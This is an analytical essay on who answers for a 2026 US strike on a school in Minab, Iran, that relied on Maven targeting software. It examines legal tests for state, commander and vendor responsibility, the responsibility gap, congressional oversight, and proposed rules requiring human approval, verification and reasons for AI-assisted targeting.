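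Investigators could test this by loading the February version of Maven with the record as it stood then and checking whether the screen displayed the date of the image, the analyst's note or any warning. They could then give the same file to several targeting teams, some with Maven and some without, and count how many notice the school.

Palantir told Bloomberg that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies", and that no evidence shows its software was at fault. Two people familiar with its contracts agreed that the government is mainly responsible for the data. They added that users of such tools often form expectations that differ from the contract. Since the strike, Palantir has built the check that staff wrongly thought they already had, a function that re-examines the intelligence behind a target and flags inconsistencies. One person said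 it had already caught some.

### Who answers for each failure

The table lists the points at which a strike like this can go wrong. The last column shows the people an inquiry should question, who are not necessarily guilty.

| Point of failure | What is public about Minab | Who answers for it |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Old classification; the 2019 note sat in an unconnected system | Intelligence officials who maintain the database, and those who left the systems unconnected |
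| Model | No evidence of a misidentification | The vendor's engineers, and the officials who tested and accepted the software |
| Threshold | Nothing on how old an image or record could be | Whoever set the limit, or had the authority to set one and didn't |
| Nomination | The site became a recommended first-day target | The targeting staff who put it forward |
| Review | Some staff relied on Maven to find stale data | The reviewers, and the superiors who gave them their time and staff |
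| Approval | The approving officer and what that officer saw are secret | That officer |
| Policy | A compressed schedule and cuts to civilian protection | Hegseth and the president |

The officials say that no single catastrophic decision caused the strike. The political theorist Dennis Thompson called this the problem of many hands in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980). So many people contribute to a government's act that it is hard to say who is responsible for it. He argued that each official still answers for their own contribution. One person's blame doesn't shrink because others share it. Even if the person who kept the database was careless, the officer who ignored a warning about it is no less at fault.

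Under Thompson's approach, people who never saw the target can also be responsible. Whoever decided to leave civilian-protection staff out of the planning could not have known about this school, but could have known that the staff's job was to identify places like it. It is uncertain whether their review would have found the school.

### The tests for legal responsibility

#### The state

A state is responsible for an act that is attributable to it and breaches one of its international obligations. Attribution is easy because the law attributes to a state everything its armed forces do, even when they disobey orders, and whatever software they use. Nobody has to identify a guilty individual to establish the state's responsibility.

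The dispute is therefore over whether the United States breached its legal duty. In September a United Nations fact-finding mission concluded that the United States had "failed in its obligation to do everything feasible to verify" the target, and that the failure "went beyond negligence". Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike* reports that the mission classed the strike as an indiscriminate attack and a war crime. A White House spokeswoman replied that the UN Human Rights Council had "accomplished nothing for human rights" and that only Iran had committed war crimes. Neither the United States nor Iran has ratified Additional Protocol I, so the duty to verify has to rest on customary law, which binds states without a treaty.

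Verification seems to have been feasible, based on a rough estimate. Suppose an analyst needs ten minutes to find a recent picture of a site and compare it with the database. Checking 1,000 targets would take about 167 hours, or just over two eight-hour days for ten analysts. Checking only the sites with old images would take less time. A tight schedule is a weak defence unless somebody can explain why the attack couldn't wait two days. The need for surprise might be a reason, but planners would have to show that it applied to a compound in Minab.

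A state responsible for a wrongful strike owes reparation. States sometimes pay without admitting a breach, as the United States did in 1996, when it agreed to give $61.8 million to the families of Iranians killed on Iran Air Flight 655.

#### The commander

Commanders answer for their own orders by the same tests as anyone else accused of a crime. They can also be responsible for crimes that their subordinates commit. Under the statute of the International Criminal Court (ICC), a prosecutor has to prove that:

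- the commander had effective control over the people who committed the crime;
- the commander knew, or in the circumstances should have known, that they were committing it or about to;
- the commander failed to take necessary and reasonable measures to prevent it, or to have it investigated and punished.

Command responsibility applies only if a subordinate committed a crime, and a program can't commit one. If everyone in the chain made an honest mistake, there was no crime for the commander to prevent or punish, however badly the commander ran the headquarters. Neither the United States nor Iran has joined the International Criminal Court, so the court could take the case only if Iran accepted its jurisdiction or the UN Security Council referred it.

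The committee that reviewed NATO's 1999 campaign held that the aircrew who bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade were not responsible for being given the wrong target. It also held that prosecuting senior leaders would be inappropriate because another agency had misinformed them. An officer who saw only the words "IRGC facility" in February 2026 could use the same defence, but it would be much weaker if the officer had also seen a warning that the entry was out of date.

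#### The individual under criminal law

Criminal law distinguishes people by their state of mind. Someone who knew the building was a school and attacked it acted with intent, but nobody has produced evidence that anyone did this. Someone who knew of a serious risk that the record was wrong, and went ahead anyway, was reckless. Someone who should have noticed the risk but didn't was negligent.

The ICC's statute covers "intentionally" directing an attack against civilians. In its 2003 judgement on Stanislav Galić, a Bosnian Serb general, the Yugoslavia tribunal accepted recklessness, but not negligence, as sufficient for the crime of attacking civilians. American military law can punish a negligent officer for dereliction of duty, but such cases seldom reach a court. In 2015 an American gunship attacked a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, and killed 42 people. The military concluded that this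 was not a war crime because the personnel hadn't known they were hitting a hospital. It disciplined 16 people and charged none. It published a redacted report on Kunduz within seven months, but has not published one on Minab after almost nine.

When a person relies on software, their fault tends to be negligence rather than recklessness. An analyst who doubts a record and stays silent knowingly takes a risk, while one who trusts Maven to catch bad records doesn't realise there is a risk. Automation bias can therefore work as a defence, and the more a staff trusts its system, the harder its members are to convict. A force that wants to prevent this can have the software display the age of each record and require a named officer to accept it.

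The warnings that CNN reported matter for the same reason, and an inquiry should ask how many there were. If the database flagged ten targets out of 1,000 and a commander overrode the flag on the school, that looks reckless. If it flagged 700, the flag did little to distinguish the school from other targets, and the more important decision was to launch a campaign on mostly outdated intelligence.

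#### The vendor

A vendor's employees commit a crime only if they knowingly help someone else commit one, which is very unlikely in a case like this. A civil suit by families from Minab would probably fail in an American court because of *Koohi v. United States* (1992). In that case, families of the passengers on Flight 655 sued the US government and companies that had built the Aegis system aboard the *Vincennes*. A federal appeals court dismissed the suit, reasoning that neither the government nor its suppliers owe a duty of care to people whom the military attacks in combat.

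That leaves the buyer to hold the vendor to account through the contract. Palantir's new checking function doesn't prove that the old version was defective, and American courts generally don't let claimants use a later improvement as proof of an earlier fault, because this would discourage companies from making improvements. Whether Palantir knew what users expected matters more. Several former senior officers work for the company, and some of them have high-level clearances and keep the software running at CENTCOM's headquarters in Tampa. If they heard staff say that Maven would catch old records, they should have corrected the mistake.

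### The responsibility gap

Some philosophers think that learning machines can leave nobody to blame. In *The Responsibility Gap* (2004), Andreas Matthias argued that people are responsible for a machine only to the extent that they can predict and control what it does. A machine that keeps learning after it leaves the factory can behave in ways that neither its maker nor its operator could foresee, so it would be unjust to hold either of them responsible.

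In *Killer Robots* (2007), Robert Sparrow imagined an autonomous aircraft that bombs soldiers who are trying to surrender. He argued that no one could fairly be held responsible. The programmers may have warned that it could choose the wrong targets, the officer who sent it could not control its choice, and the machine can't be meaningfully punished because it can't suffer. Sparrow held that a war is just only if someone can fairly answer for the deaths in it, and concluded that armies should not use such weapons.

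The usual reply is that decision-support software doesn't create this gap, because a person receives the recommendation and decides. Minab supports this reply up to a point. In the public account, no machine did anything that people couldn't have foreseen. A database was out of date, which people knew could happen, and any of several officials could have ordered a check.

A person who formally makes a decision may have had little control over the result. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a person a moral crumple zone. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, whereas a human operator can absorb the blame for an accident and protect the technology's reputation. One of her cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, which early accounts blamed on operators. A control-room light had led them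 to think a valve was closed, but the light showed only that the system had sent the signal to close it. An undated map label reading "IRGC facility" could mislead an analyst in the same way. Dorsey and Bo argue that cognitive bias, system errors and speed can distort accountability as well as oversight.

Under Elish's argument, an officer who used a bad system can still be to blame. An inquiry can ask whether the officer had the information that would have revealed the mistake, had enough time to look at it, and could have refused without damaging their career. Blaming the officer is fair if all three were true, but most of the blame belongs to whoever designed the job if the officer had 72 seconds and no access to the image.

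Simpson thinks the gap can arise even when a competent commander has time to think. He argues that systems whose best advice nobody can anticipate or explain will redistribute responsibility within a force and leave "blameworthiness gaps". His examples include a series of simulated dogfights in which an AI beat a human pilot 5–0. The AI favoured head-on gun attacks, which are so dangerous that air forces forbid them in training.

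Suppose a planning system recommends something equally strange, the commander follows it because it has been right many times, and a company of soldiers dies. She can't be blamed for missing a flaw that no expert could see. She would still have to explain the result and put it right, but much of the responsibility would shift to the people who tested the system and decided what it could be used for. This is a good reason to name those people before the system goes into service. This reasoning hardly applies to Minab, where the target was a naval compound, the kind a human planner would have chosen.

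### What an inquiry needs to find on file

An inquiry can apply these tests only if it can reconstruct the decision. The US military has said of earlier strikes that it had no way of knowing whether AI contributed to them. A useful record would hold the output exactly as the user saw it, its uncertainty, the settings and who chose them, the time people spent, the sources they checked, and the value judgement in separate words from the estimate. Here is an invented entry for the commander who approved the strike on the bridge:

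| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Output as shown | Road bridge. Chance of destruction 80%. Delay 12 to 18 hours. Civilian deaths 6 (0 to 25). No recommendation displayed |
| Uncertainty | Delay is a guess about enemy bridging equipment. Population data is five weeks old |
| Settings | Ceiling of 10 expected deaths, set by the division commander on 3 May, expires 3 June. Software version 4.2 |
| Sources checked | Live drone video, 14:05 to 14:20. Satellite image from the previous day. No-strike list from that morning |
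| Not checked | Whether the hospital on the far bank has another road |
| Time spent | Targeting officer 21 minutes, commander 15 minutes |
| Alternatives | A strike at 02:00 (1 expected death). Rejected: the brigade will be across before dusk |
| Estimate accepted? | Yes. Video shows normal traffic |
| Value judgement | "The strike has about a 27% chance of saving the division's supply road. I judge that worth six expected deaths." |
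| Disagreement | The deputy would not strike at these odds |
| Approval lapses if | The reserve arrives, the brigade crosses or a crowd forms on the bridge |

If the strike kills thirty people, investigators can see whether the estimate was bad, the traffic changed, or the commander knowingly accepted the risk. The "not checked" line exposes a gap she might prefer to hide, but it also protects her from a later claim that she ignored the hospital. At Minab, the corresponding line would have required somebody to write down the year of the latest image, and that person would have had to enter an old year, look for a newer image, or enter a false one.

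Software can fill in most of the fields. If the people involved need two minutes per target for the rest, 1,000 targets would take about 33 hours, much less than the time Maven saves. The force should store the entries where neither the unit nor the vendor can alter them, and keep the old version of the software so investigators can run it again.

Officers who expect an inquiry may write to protect themselves. Military aviation partly addresses this problem by separating safety investigations, which aim to prevent the next crash and keep witnesses' statements confidential, from investigations that can lead to punishment. A similar arrangement for targeting would probably produce more candid accounts, provided that a second, public inquiry still dealt with blame.

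### What Congress asked about AI in Iran

In the first days of the war, the leaders of the House Armed Services Committee said they knew little about the military's use of AI. Mike Rogers, its Republican chair, told NOTUS that he couldn't say whether a person approved every strike. "My plate is full already," he said. "I'm not looking for detail like that." Adam Smith, the senior Democrat, wanted much more information and said he would push for classified briefings. Rob Wittman, another Republican member, was confident that a human was always in the loop. He may well have been right, including about the strike on the school, which people evidently approved.

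On 12 March more than 120 House Democrats wrote to Hegseth. Common Dreams' *Question for Hegseth* quotes their letter, which asked:

- what role AI had in selecting targets, assessing intelligence and making legal determinations;
- whether people reviewed its output, and at what point;
- whether the military had used AI, including Maven, to identify the school as a target;
- if so, whether a human had verified the target's accuracy.

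The day before, CENTCOM's commander, Admiral Brad Cooper, had confirmed in a video that his forces were using "a variety of advanced AI tools" to sift data. He didn't say what the tools had done in Minab. A "yes" to the letter's last question would also reveal little, because it would be true even if somebody had only compared the coordinates with the old database entry. Members would learn more by asking for the date of the newest image anyone looked at and the name of the person who accepted it.

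Later efforts focused on getting the investigation released. In May, Cooper told lawmakers that he was committed to transparency. In July, lawmakers demanded the findings (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). At a hearing on 16 September, witnesses warned that human approval may not be enough to control decisions made with AI, according to Oliverio (2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). That month, Thomas Massie, a Republican, introduced a resolution to impeach Hegseth that linked the strike to Hegseth's cuts in civilian protection and his removal of senior military lawyers. On 8 October, more than 70 Democrats wrote to Hegseth again about civilian deaths.

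Members of Congress have also had trouble seeing the war for themselves. On 3 March Hegseth ordered that no congressional delegation get support in CENTCOM's region without his personal approval, according to 72news.ru's summary of reporting by The Atlantic. The Pentagon then refused visits by Senator Chris Murphy, a Democrat who wanted to see the CENTCOM headquarters in Qatar, and Senator Joni Ernst, a Republican.

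The public knows about Maven's part in the strike only from unnamed officials who spoke to journalists. Some members of Congress may have learned more in classified briefings, but Senator Kirsten Gillibrand, who sits on the Armed Services Committee, was still demanding the investigation report on 15 October. A provision in the House defence bill would require the Pentagon to hand over the report within 30 days of its completion, so the Pentagon could withhold it for as long as it calls the investigation unfinished.

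## What doctrine and law require of the human decision

The law of armed conflict doesn't specify what a person must do with a machine's recommendation before accepting it. Armed forces, legislators and diplomats have tried to write more specific rules. It helps to compare these rules by asking whether they cover decision support or only weapons, which decisions a person must make, what that person must know or do, and who checks compliance.

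### The American directive on autonomous weapons

The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, first issued in 2012 and last revised in 2023, requires autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. Under this standard, a person may assess the surroundings, decide to deploy a weapon and then let it operate without manual control, according to a Congressional Research Service analyst cited in *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026). The phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" has never had a clear definition, according to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026).

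The directive is more exact about who must review a weapon. Three senior officials must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development, and three must approve it again before forces use it. The deputy secretary can waive this review for an urgent military need, but must now notify Congress in writing within 30 days.

Decision-support software mostly falls outside these rules. If Maven nominates a building and an officer sends a guided bomb to destroy it, the bomb attacks only what a person selected, so the directive treats it as semi-autonomous at most and doesn't require the senior review. The directive doesn't regulate how the officer selected the building, so a headquarters could hand most of its target development to software without triggering a review.

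The department's 2020 ethical principles for AI cover decision support. They call for personnel to use appropriate judgement and care, but don't reserve any particular decision for a person. The division responsible for the principles is short of staff.

Two documents from 2026 point towards faster adoption. In an AI strategy memo of 9 January, Defense Secretary Hegseth wrote that "speed wins" and that moving too slowly is riskier than "imperfect alignment". On 5 June President Trump issued National Security Presidential Memorandum 11, ordering Hegseth to update Directive 3000.09 within 90 days and review it every year. One stated aim is that AI systems should "respect the chain of command and operational authorities". Software can meet that standard by carrying out an authorised officer's order, whether or not the officer had good grounds for it. The update was due by 3 September, so anyone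 working under the directive may need to check that they have the current text.

### The 2027 defence bill

Congress could change the current requirements through the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual bill that sets military policy. The House and Senate have drafted quite different rules.

The House Armed Services Committee's *H.R. 8800—National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*, a subcommittee draft from May, would extend the Pentagon's rules to decision support. It would give the department a year to write policies for software that would "support, recommend, or materially influence operational decisions" about force. The draft names operational planning, target development, engagement recommendations and weaponeering (matching weapons to targets). In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*, Bryan Clark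 of the Hudson Institute, a think tank, calls this a "big change".

The draft leaves most of the content of the new policies to the Pentagon. They would have to cover testing, training, overrides, traceability and accountability, but the draft sets no minimum for any of these. A policy that let an officer click "approve" after ten seconds might comply. The later House text that Basumallik and colleagues describe goes a little further by requiring procedures to identify the commanders or operators who authorise, supervise and end a use of force. The Pentagon would also report to Congress twice a year until the end of 2032 on which systems it had approved, restricted or suspended.

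Another section of the House draft sets a goal of putting new AI models on the department's shared platforms within 30 days of their public release. That leaves little time to find out how a new model behaves when a staff asks it to plan an attack.

The Senate's version, the Senate Armed Services Committee's *S. 4784* (2026), keeps the directive's phrase about appropriate judgement and adds that commanders must be able to exercise "ultimate human responsibility". The addition echoes the title of Senator Mark Kelly's bill, the *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026). *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure 'ultimate human responsibility'* (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026) describes his provision as a way to keep people in authority over lethal force. Arms Control Today reports that the committee took substantial parts of Kelly's bill but mainly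 followed one by Senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed.

The committee's text is more concrete than the House draft. Covered systems would have to:

- let operators supervise them and intervene or stop them;
- have fail-safe mechanisms that allow manual control;
- give controllers adequate monitoring data;
- keep records of the data and logic behind target selection.

The text would also forbid using AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. It would not forbid using AI to choose nuclear targets, a ban Senator Kirsten Gillibrand had proposed.

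It is less clear how far the Senate rules reach decision support. Coons's bill, as filed in the U.S. Senate (2026), covers any "autonomous weapon system or artificial intelligence capability", but it defines its two risk levels in terms of weapon systems. Level 1 is for those whose failure would pose little or no risk to life, and level 2 is for those whose failure would pose a moderate to high risk. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026) describes a ban on using AI to apply lethal force without appropriate human judgement, and a planning program doesn't apply force. The safeguards also fit weapons better. An operator can stop a drone in flight, but stopping a decision-support system doesn't correct a wrong name that an analyst has already accepted. The duty to keep records would be the most useful part for a system like Maven.

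The Senate committee wants the Pentagon's operational test office to confirm that covered systems work in realistic conditions. Hegseth has already cut that office's staff, and the Pentagon's latest budget request would cut its funding by two-thirds.

The most demanding proposal is a separate House bill, the Human Authority over Autonomous Weapons Act, which Democrats Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs introduced with Republican Tom Barrett. According to Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons*, the bill would require "human oversight, approval, or a human-in-the-loop" for any intentionally lethal use of an autonomous or AI-enabled weapon. The word "or" weakens this requirement, because one person watching fifty strikes on a dashboard might count as oversight. For five years after enactment, commanders would also have to verify AI-generated targets with a source that isn't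 AI. Missile defence would be exempt.

None of these proposals was law in early December 2026. The Senate committee approved its bill by 18 votes to 9 on 10 June, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FY2027 NDAA* (2026). On 14 July a motion to begin debate in the full Senate failed by 50 votes to 46, short of the 60 it needed. Democrats blocked it because of the bill's cost and, according to CBS News' *Senate Democrats block must-pass defense policy bill over Iran war objections* (2026), the war with Iran. The House passed its version on 22 July by 216 votes to 212, according to Gungor and Guldogan's *US House passes defense authorization bill* (2026). MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate* gives the vote as 219 to 206, but the party breakdown in Gungor and Guldogan's account adds up to 216.

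Congress was negotiating the final text in late November (Huber, 2026, *Congress Is Cutting a Defense Deal. Who's Checking the Strategy?*). Senator Tim Kaine expected it to be settled together with defence spending (Defense Daily, *Kaine*). In a memo published on 3 December, the Pentagon still planned to seek legislation that month for a new Autonomous Warfare Command (Defense Daily, *Pentagon Sets Milestones For Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support Looks Tenuous*). Both chambers must pass the compromise before it goes to the president. The negotiators could combine the House's wide coverage with the Senate's record-keeping duty, or drop both.

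### Britain, NATO, Israel and China

Britain's Ministry of Defence directive on dependable AI, JSP 936 (2024), covers AI throughout the ministry and the armed forces, including decision support. It requires each major defence organisation to name a senior officer responsible for AI. It builds on five principles from 2022, one of which is that the relevant people must appropriately understand AI systems and their outputs. An officer who takes a score of 0.93 to mean "confirmed" doesn't meet that standard. But the directive regulates how the ministry develops and uses AI much more closely than it regulates any single strike, and the people who check compliance work mainly for the ministry.

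NATO adopted six principles for the responsible use of AI in 2021, including lawfulness, explainability and clear human responsibility. They apply to every military use but don't require a person to make any particular decision. In March 2025 the alliance bought a version of Maven for its operational command, six months after setting out what it needed. Member states keep their own legal duties in NATO operations, and each can refuse to let its forces strike a target. A Danish or Dutch lawyer who can refuse a target nominated by the United States provides a useful check, but a weaker one if every country is using the same Maven map.

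Israel's stated policy comes closest to a duty to verify every target. The military says that an analyst must examine each target independently and confirm that it is lawful to attack, whatever the software suggested. But the weakest checks that insiders have described are also Israeli, and some confirmed only that the target was male. If those accounts are accurate, someone outside the targeting staff needed to check whether analysts were following the rule.

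China has published no comparable rule for its commanders, so outsiders rely on official statements and debate in the military press. In a 2021 position paper, the government said relevant weapons must remain under human control. Commentators in *PLA Daily*, the armed forces' newspaper, have argued that people should plan and control while AI carries out the plan. But the same press has complained for about a decade about officers with the "five incapables", who cannot judge a situation, understand their superiors' intentions, make operational decisions, deploy troops or handle surprises. Dennis Blasko, a retired American officer, collected such self-criticism in *The Chinese Military Speaks to Itself, Revealing Doubts* (2019).

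That complaint makes decision-support software attractive as a remedy for weak commanders, but a commander who can't make operational decisions is poorly placed to correct those a machine makes. Chinese commanders also share authority with political commissars, and Communist Party committees make major decisions collectively. A committee may catch a mistake that one officer would miss, but collective approval makes it harder to identify who judged the plan acceptable.

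### International texts

Existing treaty law provides one check, in Additional Protocol I, which requires its parties to review the legality of any new weapon, means or method of warfare. It is unsettled whether software that only recommends targets counts as a means or method. States also rarely publish their reviews.

Newer texts cover decision support more clearly but aren't binding. The most specific is the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which the United States launched in 2023. It calls on states to train the people who use or approve the use of military AI so that they understand its limits and reduce the risk of automation bias. No outside body checks whether states do this. An early version also called for human control over nuclear decisions, but the final one left this out. The American and Chinese presidents affirmed that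 principle separately in November 2024.

The summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) have produced similar texts with shrinking support from the major powers. The votes and endorsements show how the politics have moved:

| Text | Date | Support | Major powers outside it |
|---|---|---|---|
| REAIM call to action, The Hague | February 2023 | About 60 states, including the US and China | Russia |
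| Political Declaration | 2023 | 58 states by November 2024 | China, Russia |
| REAIM blueprint, Seoul | September 2024 | About 60 states | China, Russia |
| UN resolution on military AI | December 2024 | 159 for, 2 against, 5 abstentions | Russia |
| UN resolution on autonomous weapons | December 2025 | 164 for, 6 against, 7 abstentions | US, Russia |
| REAIM declaration, A Coruña | February 2026 | 35 of 85 states attending | US, China |

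The 2024 resolution affirmed that international law applies to military AI throughout its life cycle. A follow-up resolution in 2025 arranged informal talks in Geneva for 2026, where participants could only exchange views. The United States voted for the resolutions on autonomous weapons in 2023 and 2024 but against the one in 2025.

The only talks aimed at new international rules concern weapons. The 128 parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons ended a review conference on 21 November 2026 by agreeing to "elaborate" an instrument on lethal autonomous weapons over two years. Banner and Backbone's *No Binding Killer-Robot Rules Before 2028. The U.S. Wanted Slower Talks*, a digest of press reports, explains that the chair had proposed a mandate to negotiate a legally binding protocol, but some countries rejected the word "negotiate". Nearly 100 states wanted binding rules soon,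 while the United States had proposed five more years of work towards a non-binding text. Because the convention decides by consensus, any party can block the result.

Even a binding protocol might not cover Maven and Lavender. The expert group's working definition covers weapons that can identify or select targets and engage them without human intervention. Human Rights Watch wants a treaty that guarantees meaningful human control and bans autonomous weapons that target people. The ICRC has proposed bans on unpredictable and anti-personnel autonomous weapons, with limits on the targets, area and duration of the rest. A system that only recommends people for attack would fall outside such bans as long as someone approves each strike. The ICRC makes separate recommendations for decision-support software, such as letting users challenge its output. Blanchard and Bruun, writing for SIPRI, treat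 the weapons debate as a source of ideas for rules on decision support, but the differences they describe mean that states can't simply apply the same rules to both.

The main rules and proposals compare as follows:

| Rule | Covers decision support? | What people must decide, know or do | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directive 3000.09 (2023) | Mostly not | Exercise "appropriate" judgement over force | Senior officials, before development and use |
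| House committee draft | Yes, including planning | The Pentagon would decide | The Pentagon, reporting to Congress |
| Senate committee text | Partly | Supervise, intervene, keep records | The Pentagon's test office |
| Human Authority Act | AI-generated targets | Oversee or approve lethal use; verify targets without AI | Unclear |
| JSP 936 | Yes | Understand the system and its outputs | Officials within British defence |
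| NATO principles | Yes | Take clear responsibility | NATO bodies and member states |
| Israel's stated policy | Yes | Examine each target independently | The military itself |
| Political Declaration | Yes | Train users to limit automation bias | Nobody outside each state |
| Weapons-convention talks | Probably not | To be agreed | To be agreed |

### Approving, verifying and giving reasons

Under a duty to approve, someone with authority must say yes before a strike. That person must answer for the decision and has a chance to stop the strike. But an officer can meet this duty in seconds, or approve a whole list of targets with one signature. A law requiring human approval would have made no difference to the strike on the school in Minab, which people evidently approved.

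A duty to verify requires someone to find evidence for the facts behind the recommendation. Research on automation bias supports this check more than any other. Legislators can also write it as a specific requirement. For example, the European Union's AI Act, which doesn't apply to military systems, generally requires two competent people to separately confirm a remote biometric match before anyone acts on it.

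The five-year duty in the Human Authority Act would need careful definitions. An officer who compared Maven's recommendation for the Minab site with the outdated database entry could claim to have used a non-AI source, since people had made that entry. A lawyer could also argue that the target wasn't "AI-generated", because Maven only returned an old record as a recommendation. A recent satellite picture would have been a much better check, even if a model had outlined the school's painted walls in it. Nearly all satellite pictures and intercepted calls may soon pass through some AI tool before reaching an analyst, so a strict ban on AI sources could exclude the best evidence. The rule should instead require a recent source that doesn't depend on the recommendation or the record behind it, and should apply to every target, however the staff found it.

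The duty to verify covers only facts. If a strike would kill a correctly identified junior fighter and 15 civilians, an officer could verify every fact and never ask whether killing the fighter justifies killing the civilians. The duty is also a poor fit for planning, because a staff can verify that a road exists or that a unit has fuel, but no second source can confirm that retaking a port is worth 40 civilian deaths.

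A duty to give reasons would require the person approving a strike or plan to write down its purpose and why that purpose justifies the expected harm. It would not have prevented the strike on the school, because "Weakens the IRGC on the first day of the war" would have been a sincere reason based on a false belief about the building.

Officers can also give reasons without having thought about the case. A supervisor can spot a pasted sentence, but a language model can now write 200 different, plausible reasons within minutes, so variety no longer shows that anybody thought about them. A supervisor could instead pick a few approvals each week and ask the officer to say, without the file, which fact would have changed the decision. The commander who approved the strike on the bridge could answer at once that the reserve's arrival would have changed hers, but an officer who had only accepted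 a generated paragraph would probably struggle.

The table sets the three duties against the ways a human check can fail:

| How the check fails | Duty to approve | Duty to verify | Duty to give reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too little time | A click satisfies it | Helps if the rule specifies the check | A pasted sentence satisfies it |
| Too much trust in the software | No protection | Helps if the source is independent | Little protection |
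| An outdated record | No protection | Helps if the evidence is recent | Little protection |
| Nobody asks whether the harm is justified | No protection | No protection | Helps if the officer wrote the reason |
| Nobody can tell later who decided what | Names a person | Shows what that person checked | Shows what that person judged |

For a planned strike, the three duties work best together. An armed force could write the rule as follows: "A named person must confirm what the target is from recent evidence that doesn't depend on the nomination. The commander must then write what the attack is for and why that justifies the expected harm. Approval without both is invalid." For a campaign plan, the commander's reasons matter more than verification, and staff should also give reasons for the option the commander rejected.

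None of these requirements should apply to a decision to hold fire. If an officer needed a second source before acting on a warning that children were in a building, people the rule was meant to protect could be killed during the delay.

### The cost in speed and lives

Opponents of rigid duties argue that delay also causes deaths. A missile launcher that drives away during a check may fire at a base or a town an hour later. The objection holds for some targets, and the threshold arithmetic can help identify them.

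Suppose software makes 1,000 identifications, of which 50 are wrong, and verification catches 40 of the 50. A commander who thinks a wrongful strike is nine times as bad as a missed target would accept missing up to 360 targets to prevent those 40 wrongful strikes. The duty to verify is therefore justified as long as the delay lets fewer than 360 of the 950 real targets, or 38%, escape. It is easily justified for buildings, which can't move, but may not be for vehicles that stop for only a few minutes.

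The limit also depends on how much harm a missed target would do. If each launcher that escapes kills as many people as a wrongful strike does, the two errors may be equally bad. In that case, the duty to check is justified only if fewer than 40 of the 950 launchers, or about 4%, escape. A rule requiring the same half-hour check for a launcher about to fire and for an empty barracks would be hard to defend.

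The Human Authority Act's exemption for missile defence addresses part of this problem. A crew shooting down an incoming missile has no time to check a second source, and the target seldom has civilians aboard. It is less clear whether the exemption would cover an attack on the launcher before it fires. Congress should settle this, because "missile defence" could otherwise come to include any strike on a site that might hold missiles.

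Another objection is that the rules will outlast the problems they address. William Bender, a retired general and former Air Force chief information officer, supports oversight by Congress but told Air & Space Forces Magazine that the difficulty will be "loosening the restrictions in a timely fashion" as the tools improve. Basumallik and colleagues suggest that detailed rules should expire after a year or two, so that Congress has to reconsider them. The five-year limit in the Human Authority Act is similar, but its date is set before anyone knows how well the software will perform. Congress could instead end the duty for a type of target once independent tests show that extra verification no longer catches enough errors to justify the delay. This would require a test office with enough staff.

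Armed forces also need a way to depart from a rule in an emergency. The waiver under Directive 3000.09 is a model, since a senior official must grant it and the Pentagon must notify Congress within 30 days. But Basumallik and colleagues point out that the Pentagon need not tell Congress promptly when a waiver lasts longer than expected. A waiver from verification should therefore name the operation, the officer who granted it and the hour it ends.
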